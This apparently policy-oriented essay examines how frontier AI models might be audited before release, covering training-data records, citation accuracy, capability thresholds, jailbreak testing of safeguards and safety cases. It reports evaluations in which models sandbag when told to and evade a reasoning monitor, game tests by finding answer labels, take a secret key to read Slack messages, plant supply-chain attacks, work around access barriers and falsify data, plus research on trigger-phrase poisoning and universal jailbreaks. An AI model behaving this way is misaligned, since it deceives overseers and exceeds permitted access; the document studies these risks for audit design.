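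IBM's perfect score on data shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. Wan and colleagues infer from the wide gap between companies that secrecy is largely a choice. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and its model was not competing at the frontier, so disclosure may have hurt it less than it would hurt OpenAI.

Copyright lawsuits are a harder problem. Wan and colleagues think these lawsuits discourage openness, and Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one. Confidential access protects a trade secret better than it protects a company from being sued, because a court might order the auditor to hand over what it found. A developer that expects copyright claims has a reason to keep sparse records, and a clearance rule would have to penalize missing records heavily enough to outweigh that.

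A public list of every training item would also expose private information further, since training data can include people's messages, medical stories and conversations with chatbots. Recording only the sources avoids most of this exposure. The EU template, for example, requires a company to say which of its services supplied user data, without describing any user. An auditor checking individual documents would still see some personal information and would need to work inside the developer's secure systems.

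No person could review 3 billion documents, but storing an address and a date for each, at about 100 bytes per document, would take only around 300 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Working out who owns each document and on what terms is harder. Source-level records make this manageable, because one agreement with a newspaper can cover a million articles. For small websites the terms may remain unknown, and an accurate record would have to mark them as such. The EU already allows gaps for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Their developers have until August 2027 to publish, and may declare gaps if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover.

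### What training data reveals about safety

Training records would help most with judging the developer's tests. If the questions in a safety or ability test were in the training data, the model may have learned the answers, which would make its score misleading. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. An auditor with a searchable copy of the training data could measure the overlap.

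Records can also show whether a developer kept dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the subject afterwards, which matters especially for open weights because anyone can retrain them. The models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the conversation. A filtering record would therefore support the claim that a model has not learned dangerous information, but it would not show that the model cannot help an attacker who already has that information. A model with a search engine can also find much of it without the attacker supplying it.

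Other models' outputs are a less obvious risk. Developers often train one model on another's answers, which is called distillation. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave one model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A copy of the original model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, even though the researchers had filtered out anything that referred to the trait. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. An auditor who read that data would have found nothing wrong, so the only warning would be a record of which model produced it. The EU template partly covers this by requiring developers to name the models that generated their synthetic data and link to those models' summaries. If an earlier model's summary is vague, an auditor can't use it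 to trace the training data any further.

An attacker may also plant documents on the web to corrupt a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 such documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The number needed hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among 3 billion, an auditor who sampled a million at random would have about an 8% chance of finding any of them. Records that trace a poisoned document to its source would help the developer remove the rest, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

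Even a perfect record of a model's training data would not let an auditor predict how the model behaves. Its abilities come from combining what is in that data, and much of its behaviour comes from later reinforcement learning. An auditor could not have predicted from a list of websites and licences that Claude models would enter real companies' systems while being tested in 2026.

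## Tracing a model's answers to their sources

A language model without a search tool answers from its parameters, which hold no list of sources, so it cannot show a user where an answer came from. What it learned about a drug may come from thousands of pages. If the user asks for a reference, the model produces it the same way as the rest of the answer, by choosing likely next words. The result has a plausible author, journal and year but may not match any real article. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on AI health information for patients, describes invented references and answers that included references only on request.

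Retrieval adds a source by searching a set of documents before the model answers. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common set-up. Software cuts the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from these passages and can mark which one each sentence came from. Chatbots with web search do much the same with web pages.

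The model can still misread a passage or add something it learned in training, so a link beside a sentence only gives the user a place to check it. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026).

### How a citation can fail

Models sometimes cite sources that do not exist. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC, found that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced credible-looking links to pages that had never existed, some of them on the broadcasters' own websites. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, pointed out that readers might think it had removed its reporting without explanation.

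Other sources exist but do not support the claim. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, the two cited sources lacked many of the figures in the answer. Sometimes the model calculates a figure itself. For its 2026 chatbot test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of that year. Gemini answered 12,210, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish news site TRT Haber. Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so its figure wrongly included the people who arrived on 1 August.

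A model may also write a sentence from what it learned in training and then attach a page that happens to agree. An ordinary check won't catch this, because the page does support the sentence. But if the page is later updated, the model may keep giving the old answer. The EBU study offers only indirect evidence that models do this. Perplexity attached 19 links to an answer about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake and referred to three of them. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of research without supporting the claims. An auditor could test reliance more directly by changing a figure in the retrieved page and asking again. If the answer keeps the old figure, the model probably isn't using the page. This test requires control over what the product retrieves, which members of the public don't have.

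A citation can pass all of these checks and still mislead if the source is wrong. In an earlier trial, Full Fact found that one Gemini model backed a false claim about King Charles with links to fake news articles. On health questions, the source must also suit the patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists the study's design, its age and the people it covered among the things to check.

### Precision, recall and support

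Support is a judgement of whether the cited source backs the claim as written. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim beside them. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that have at least one supporting citation.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a drug and gets four claims with three citations.

| Claim | Citation | What the source contains | Support? |
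|---|---|---|---|
| The drug halves the risk of a stroke | Journal article | A fall in risk of one fifth | No |
| Regulators approved it in 2009 | Approval notice | The same date | Yes |
| The usual dose is 10 mg a day | Package leaflet | The same dose | Yes |
| It is safe to take with ibuprofen | None | | No |

All three links work, so the answer would pass a check of links alone. Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50%. If the chatbot kept the claim about strokes but dropped its citation, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%, although the patient would be worse off. An auditor therefore needs both figures. Neither measures whether the claims are true, since the ibuprofen claim may be correct and the leaflet may be out of date.

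The scores also depend on how strictly the grader judges support. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training AI research agents, the grader accepts a citation if the source backs some key points of the claim. The journal article would probably pass under that rule because it shows that the drug lowers the risk of stroke. Precision would then be 100%.

### What the tests found

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of an excerpt from a news article. It took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and link. It used only excerpts that Google could trace within its first three results. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly,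 with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and signalled doubt only 15 times. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee better results. The researchers ran each query only once, and few people ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt, so the 60% is not an error rate for everyday answers.

The EBU study is closer to everyday use. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of four assistants. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini, then running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without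 Gemini, the overall rate of sourcing problems falls to 18%. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use their own material where possible, and this may have led Gemini to name a broadcaster without linking to it. Broadcasters also compete with chatbots for audiences, so they have an interest in the results.

A test called SourceCheckup examined whether the sources that models cited on medical questions supported the statements in their answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the models used retrieval. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked 168,021 links from three models and found that 8.2% were dead. For healthcare questions, the rate was 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3%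 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate comparison of ten mostly older systems, 3% to 13% of links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so most of those pages had probably never existed.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC (2026) measured support more directly in *Cited but Not Verified*. They had 14 models write research reports in answer to 130 queries, and an AI grader compared each claim with the page cited for it. The table covers seven of the models.

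| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

These links nearly always led to a page on the right subject, but the page often didn't support the claim. The claim could still be true, because the grader also rejected claims that the page didn't mention. The researchers calibrated the grader by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand.

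Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored well below their predecessors, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5. In two rounds of similar tests by the BBC, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. More recently, Full Fact's staff asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. They found that many answers were reliable, but that the chatbots did not consistently attribute claims to sources.

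How a model is set up can matter more than which generation it belongs to. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls (such as searches) that two models could make before answering. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that were supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too much material to combine. Rao and colleagues found a similar gap between two products that use Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 5% of links were probably invented in the product with ordinary search, compared with 13% in the "deep research" mode, which reads many more pages.

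### Labels on AI-generated content

Developers can also label what their models produce. A watermark is a pattern built into an image, recording or text that software can detect later. Metadata is information that travels with a file, such as the name of the tool that made it. Either can show that a machine made something, which is useful when people pass off generated images as photographs. In Full Fact's earlier trial, Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models all treated an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real. A label might have prevented the mistake if it had survived copying. A screenshot discards metadata, and rewriting a text can weaken its watermark, so a missing label doesn't show that a person made the content.

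Labels such as watermarks don't show whether content is true. A chatbot's correct statement of a dose and its invented reference would carry the same watermark, and a fake news article typed by a person would carry none. A developer that labels everything its model writes has therefore provided no evidence that the model's answers can be traced to their sources.

### Who should pass, and at what mark

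Because the same model can do well in one product and badly in another, the company that offers the search product should have to pass the test of live citations. The model's developer would only need to pass a narrower test, in which an auditor gives the model a fixed set of documents, some without the answer, and checks that it uses only those documents and indicates when they don't contain the answer. Developers of open-weights models could reasonably be held to this narrower test, since they don't control which search system other people connect to the model. OpenAI, which makes both the models and ChatGPT, would have to pass both tests.

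The expiry dates that Brundage and colleagues want for audit findings would matter here too, because a model can be replaced before a study of it is published. ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the EBU published its study in October 2025.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate of this kind that an Italian IT consultancy already applies to its clients' retrieval systems. The gate can promote a version, block it, send it for manual review or mark it as impossible to evaluate, and missing evidence never counts as a pass. The consultancy sets pass marks separately for each client, partly because AI graders are much less reliable on some subjects than on others. A public rule could adopt the same policy on missing evidence, but a pass would mean little to the public if every company chose its own pass mark.

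A 1% limit on dead links would be strict but easy to defend, because developers of strong models can already meet it. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool that checks links before the user sees the answer. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had rejected, and 7.5% of its links were still dead. The tool could not classify between 10% and 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits, so an auditor would have to check a sample of those by hand.

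Support is much harder. A pass mark of 95% would have failed all 14 models that Onweller and colleagues tested, and a mark of 75% would have passed only Claude Opus 4.5. Even that model would leave four or five of every 20 cited claims unsupported, so matching the pass mark to the best product would do little for a patient asking about doses. It makes more sense to base the pass mark on the harm an error could do, with a much lower tolerance for errors about medicines or legal rights than about sports results. Campaigners at the 5Rights Foundation want something similar for children, with developers showing that AI systems affecting them are safe, accurate and effective before release, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

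Companies could fairly object that human writers also misquote their sources, and none of these studies measured how often they do. A strict pass mark could also lead chatbots to refuse difficult questions, so the auditor should count refusals. In the Tow Center's test, Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The rule would have to set how much the product searches during the test. At a pass mark of 75%, GPT-5.4 would pass with two tool calls and fail badly with 150, so the auditor's test should include the deepest search available to the public.

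## Showing that a model is safe enough to release

A developer can show that a model won't help someone attack a hospital's computers by showing that it lacks the ability. If the model has the ability, the developer has to show that safeguards stop people from misusing it and that the model doesn't use it without permission. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, had become very good at breaking into well-protected computers, so OpenAI had to show both. Good records of a model's training data and working links in its answers don't show whether it could help with such an attack.

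### Whether the model has a dangerous ability

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies two, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human involvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened (specially protected) critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

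To test for High ability in biology, OpenAI gives the model four tests about laboratory work and compares each score with a warning level based on experts' answers. In three of the tests, the warning level is the score of an expert who does better than about 80% of the others. In the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn. A score below the warning level supports the claim that the model lacks High ability.

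| Test | Warning level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions on virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, because a model that declines a question may still know the answer. Scored this way, Astra exceeded three of the four warning levels, and as a precaution OpenAI treats it as High. If refusals had counted as wrong, Astra would have stayed below the warning level on the 60 tacit-knowledge questions. The comparison groups were also small, with 36 experts for the virology questions, 19 for the published protocols and 12 for the unpublished ones.

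OpenAI tests for Critical ability in biology with prediction tasks based mostly on unpublished laboratory data. In one, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses can enter cells through a protein that mammals carry. A version of Astra without refusals scored 0.45, well below the warning level of 0.75. Astra also stayed on the safe side of the warning level in the other three tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that these levels are difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the four. None of the tasks involves designing a weapon, so the results are only indirect evidence that Astra couldn't help design one.

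Scores can also be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used it to break in. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, early versions of the model found a label in the test's software that revealed how many answers were correct.

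A model could also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being told to, but OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

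Astra scored high in cybersecurity. OpenAI's experts gave it the source code of a browser and let it work without hints, supervising only for safety. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a copy of the browser that lacked some of the public version's protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

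The security company Irregular found a similar jump in ability but a lower ceiling. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 real-world hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither model solved a challenge at the hardest level, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it still classed Astra as Critical despite Irregular's results. An auditor applying the same definition might disagree about which systems count as hardened, so a clearance rule would need to name the targets in advance.

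### Measuring the help people actually get

A model that answers questions about virology correctly may still be little use to a novice at a laboratory bench. A randomised trial is the strongest way to find out whether it helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports a trial in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to use either language models or the internet. They could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from copies of its genetic material.

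The trial found no significant difference between the groups on its main measure. It is the best available evidence on whether chatbots give novices practical help, partly because the researchers guarded against bias by registering the trial before it began and their statistical plan before they learned which participants had been in which group. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, each had a representative on the advisory board. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

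The result isn't enough to clear current models for release. The participants used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times. The researchers also designed the trial to detect a benefit from language models. A release gate would need evidence that any benefit is too small to matter, and failing to detect one doesn't establish that.

Trials like this are too slow to run before every release. The laboratory work alone lasted eight weeks, while outside testers usually get days. A regulator could commission one every year or so and compare the results with the models' scores on written tests. If novices using a high-scoring model did no better than those without it, the warning levels for those tests would be too low. If they did much better, the regulator would know which scores to worry about.

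### Who sets the threshold

Anthropic uses different thresholds from OpenAI. Its CB-1 level covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

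Version 3.3 of Anthropic's safety policy also changed the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model reaches CB-2 only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that made a competent team much faster without replacing the best specialists could arguably have crossed the old threshold and would not cross the new one. If the threshold is used to decide on release, someone other than the developer would have to set it before testing begins.

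Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, using both automated tests and tests run by people. In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that the conclusion depends heavily on the tests run by people. The newest automated test it knew of dated from May. Tests run by people can capture more of what a real team would do, but an auditor can't easily repeat them before a launch.

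Comparison with an earlier model is much faster. Anthropic reasoned in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the new model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release and which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This is reasonable if the new model is weaker in every dangerous field, but a model that is not more capable overall could still be more capable in one of them. Any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would also carry over to Opus 5.

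### Whether the safeguards hold

Developers can release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two versions of one model. Fable 5.1 is available for general use, with extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests. It also runs classifiers that look for signs of harmful content in the text and in the model's internal activity, and a second model reads whatever they flag and blocks it if necessary. OpenAI restricts or bans accounts that keep trying to get harmful content.

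Testers check safeguards by attacking them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round them. OpenAI uses a fixed set of known jailbreaks and automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies. In the adaptive tests, it passes the model only if the model withstands every attempt, because a real attacker needs to succeed only once.

The evidence that a safeguard works is good if skilled testers with plenty of time and inside information can't find a reusable way round it. Four private organisations attacked Astra with access to an interface that showed which layer had blocked each request. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover both whether the attack gets prohibited help and how much it weakens the model's abilities. OpenAI itself found additional jailbreaks that produced help with attacks on software, and added measures against them. One part of its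 automated testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a powerful AI chip.

The biosecurity group SecureBio measured how often Astra's safeguards blocked harmful requests and how often they blocked harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. An auditor needs both figures, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests.

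The main weakness of testing is that attackers keep working after the test ends. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many kinds of request) against the best-defended systems. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any such model and aims to make them hard to find. Developers should therefore claim only that a successful attack would take a certain amount of skill, time and money, and the auditor should ask for an estimate of each.

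It is much harder to show that an open-weight model is safe enough to release, because people who download it can remove its refusals or run it without the developer's filters. The developer would have to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities and that retraining won't easily restore them. Removing dangerous material from the training data held up well against retraining in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, but in October 2026 AISI found that the same approach was not necessarily durable in open-weight models of proteins.

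### Whether the model behaves reliably

A model can also cause harm that no user asked for. Evaluators test for this by putting the model in a situation where breaking a rule would help it finish a task, and counting how often it breaks the rule. The table compares OpenAI's results for two models.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
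| Works around a barrier such as an "access denied" message | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks an off-limits server during an extremely hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeys improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causes a harmful outcome in simulated office software, under the standard approval policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given earlier models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one flagged run, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. The replay is the most realistic of these tests because it starts from real work, but a simulator supplied the tools' responses, and OpenAI's staff may use the model quite differently from the public.

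AISI's results were less reassuring. Its testers gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They looked for supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra did this in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

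Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests of off-limits hacking but worse than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's. Astra often reasoned that it might be in a simulation, and AISI could not yet tell how far this affected its actions. Even so, an auditor who had seen only OpenAI's tests would have had good reason to think the problem was solved. Explicit instructions helped a great deal, which suggests that developers should have to show, before clearance, that a model stays within limits users have forgotten to state.

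Apollo Research had only three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. In one simulated task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing window was short and Astra mentioned being tested in about 41% to 51% of samples, depending on its reasoning effort.

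Some failures appear only after long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests before restoring limited use. This is a good argument for letting a small number of people use a model under close supervision before wide release.

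Monitoring can limit the damage when a model misbehaves. OpenAI now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in most of its products and can pause or end a conversation. The monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can happen before it intervenes, and it can't automatically pause some requests from other companies' software. Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. In one set of tests, it followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor should therefore give less weight to monitors that read only the reasoning.

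### Everyday harms

Most chatbot users will never ask about viruses or hacking. They are more likely to get a wrong answer about a medicine, or to have a teenage child who talks to the chatbot late at night. OpenAI tests for several of these harms, but the results are harder to use in a clearance decision.

OpenAI tested Astra's safety for users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content, and found that it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all of them. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for minors switched on. In ChatGPT, those protections apply when OpenAI knows or predicts that the user is under 18, so the results are weak evidence of how Astra would respond to a 14-year-old whom the system takes for an adult. An auditor would also want to know how often the system makes that mistake.

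To test for false information, OpenAI reran conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and found that Astra made substantially fewer errors. These cases are unusually difficult, so OpenAI warns that the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores on 22 September, almost three weeks after release, because it had set up the original test incorrectly. If clearance had depended on those scores, the correction would have come too late to affect the decision.

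Bias and privacy get less attention. OpenAI's sections on model safety, health and factual errors describe no test of whether the model treats people differently because of their sex or ethnicity. Such bias may be easier to find in the application audits that Mökander and colleagues propose. OpenAI filters its training data to reduce personal information but doesn't say how much remains. In its deliberately difficult tests of data leaks during office software use, Astra leaked data in 4.5% of cases under the standard approval policy, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

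Catastrophic risks get more outside scrutiny than everyday harms. For weapons and cyberattacks, OpenAI defines its thresholds in a published policy, and organisations such as SecureBio and Irregular run their own tests. OpenAI's sections on minors, health and factual errors compare Astra with earlier models, but they set no pass mark and report no outside testing. A good reason to test catastrophic risks more heavily is that a catastrophe has to be prevented the first time, whereas everyday harms may be common enough to measure and fix after release. This is a weaker reason to release a product for children or patients without any pass mark.

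OpenAI already replays past coding tasks to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. It could do the same with a random sample of ordinary conversations about health or with teenagers. This would give an estimated error rate for typical use, which an auditor could compare with a limit. OpenAI would have to protect the privacy of the people in those conversations.

### Joining the tests into a safety case

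A safety case links test results to a conclusion about release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries and describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has to set out each step of the argument so that an auditor can challenge it, whereas a system card can list dozens of scores without explaining how they support a conclusion. AISI has published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities and an example of a case based on safeguards. OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report on Astra serves a similar purpose, and the system card contains a public summary of it.

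The following example is an argument, based on OpenAI's evidence, that releasing Astra to the public will not enable a novice to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI doesn't lay out its argument in exactly this form.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A novice would need repeated, tailored help with many laboratory steps | OpenAI's analysis of how such attacks would work, with advice from experts | Nobody can safely test it from start to finish |
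| Astra refuses most requests for that help | It refused 82.9% of those in SecureBio's test | About one request in six got through |
| Attackers can't easily get round the safeguards | Four outside organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | Someone may find one after release |
| OpenAI notices people who keep trying and restricts their accounts | A description of the procedure | OpenAI gives no figure for how often it works |

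The argument depends on OpenAI stopping an attacker after a few attempts, and this last step is the weakest because it is the one that has not been measured. If each request had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an attacker who reworded one request ten times would have about an 85% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse a similar one. Some of the answers that get through would also be of little use. An auditor could ask testers to open new accounts, pursue a harmless stand-in for the forbidden project, and record how far they get before OpenAI restricts them. It would be just as important to record whether they could then open another account.

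The argument would fail if the estimate of the model's ability were wrong. Such an error matters less here, because the example assumes that Astra can help a novice. It matters more for the claim that Astra can't help an expert create a new weapon, which rests on low scores in four prediction tasks. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers couldn't rule out that it had a catastrophic ability or that it deliberately underperformed in tests. OpenAI's sandbagging results bring Astra closer to that situation, in which a developer would have to write the safety case as though the model had the ability.

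## How much evidence is enough

If a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests an auditor sends it, the auditor still can't conclude that it never fails. The auditor can calculate the highest plausible failure rate, and a clearance rule would have to set a limit on that figure.

### What a clean run shows

If a model fails in a share p of all cases, the chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a clean run very unlikely, so the auditor can rule such rates out. By convention, they rule out every rate that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the 95% upper limit is

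p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.3%, or one failure in about 330 requests.

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, an auditor needs 29,956 test conversations without a failure. If the public has a million conversations a day with the model, it could still fail up to 100 times a day. Ten times as many tests without a failure would lower that limit to ten a day, but no amount of testing would lower it to zero.

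The daily count also depends on the definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries in the same way, but under three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any other failure to refuse, and all of these plus gibberish. A clearance rule would have to specify one definition before testing starts.

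Many test sets are far smaller than 30,000 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight widely used ones, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. The table shows how often a model with a given failure rate would get through a test without a failure.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
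| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur concludes that such tests are good evidence about common harms and very poor evidence about rare ones. A run of 299 prompts without a failure is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many prompts.

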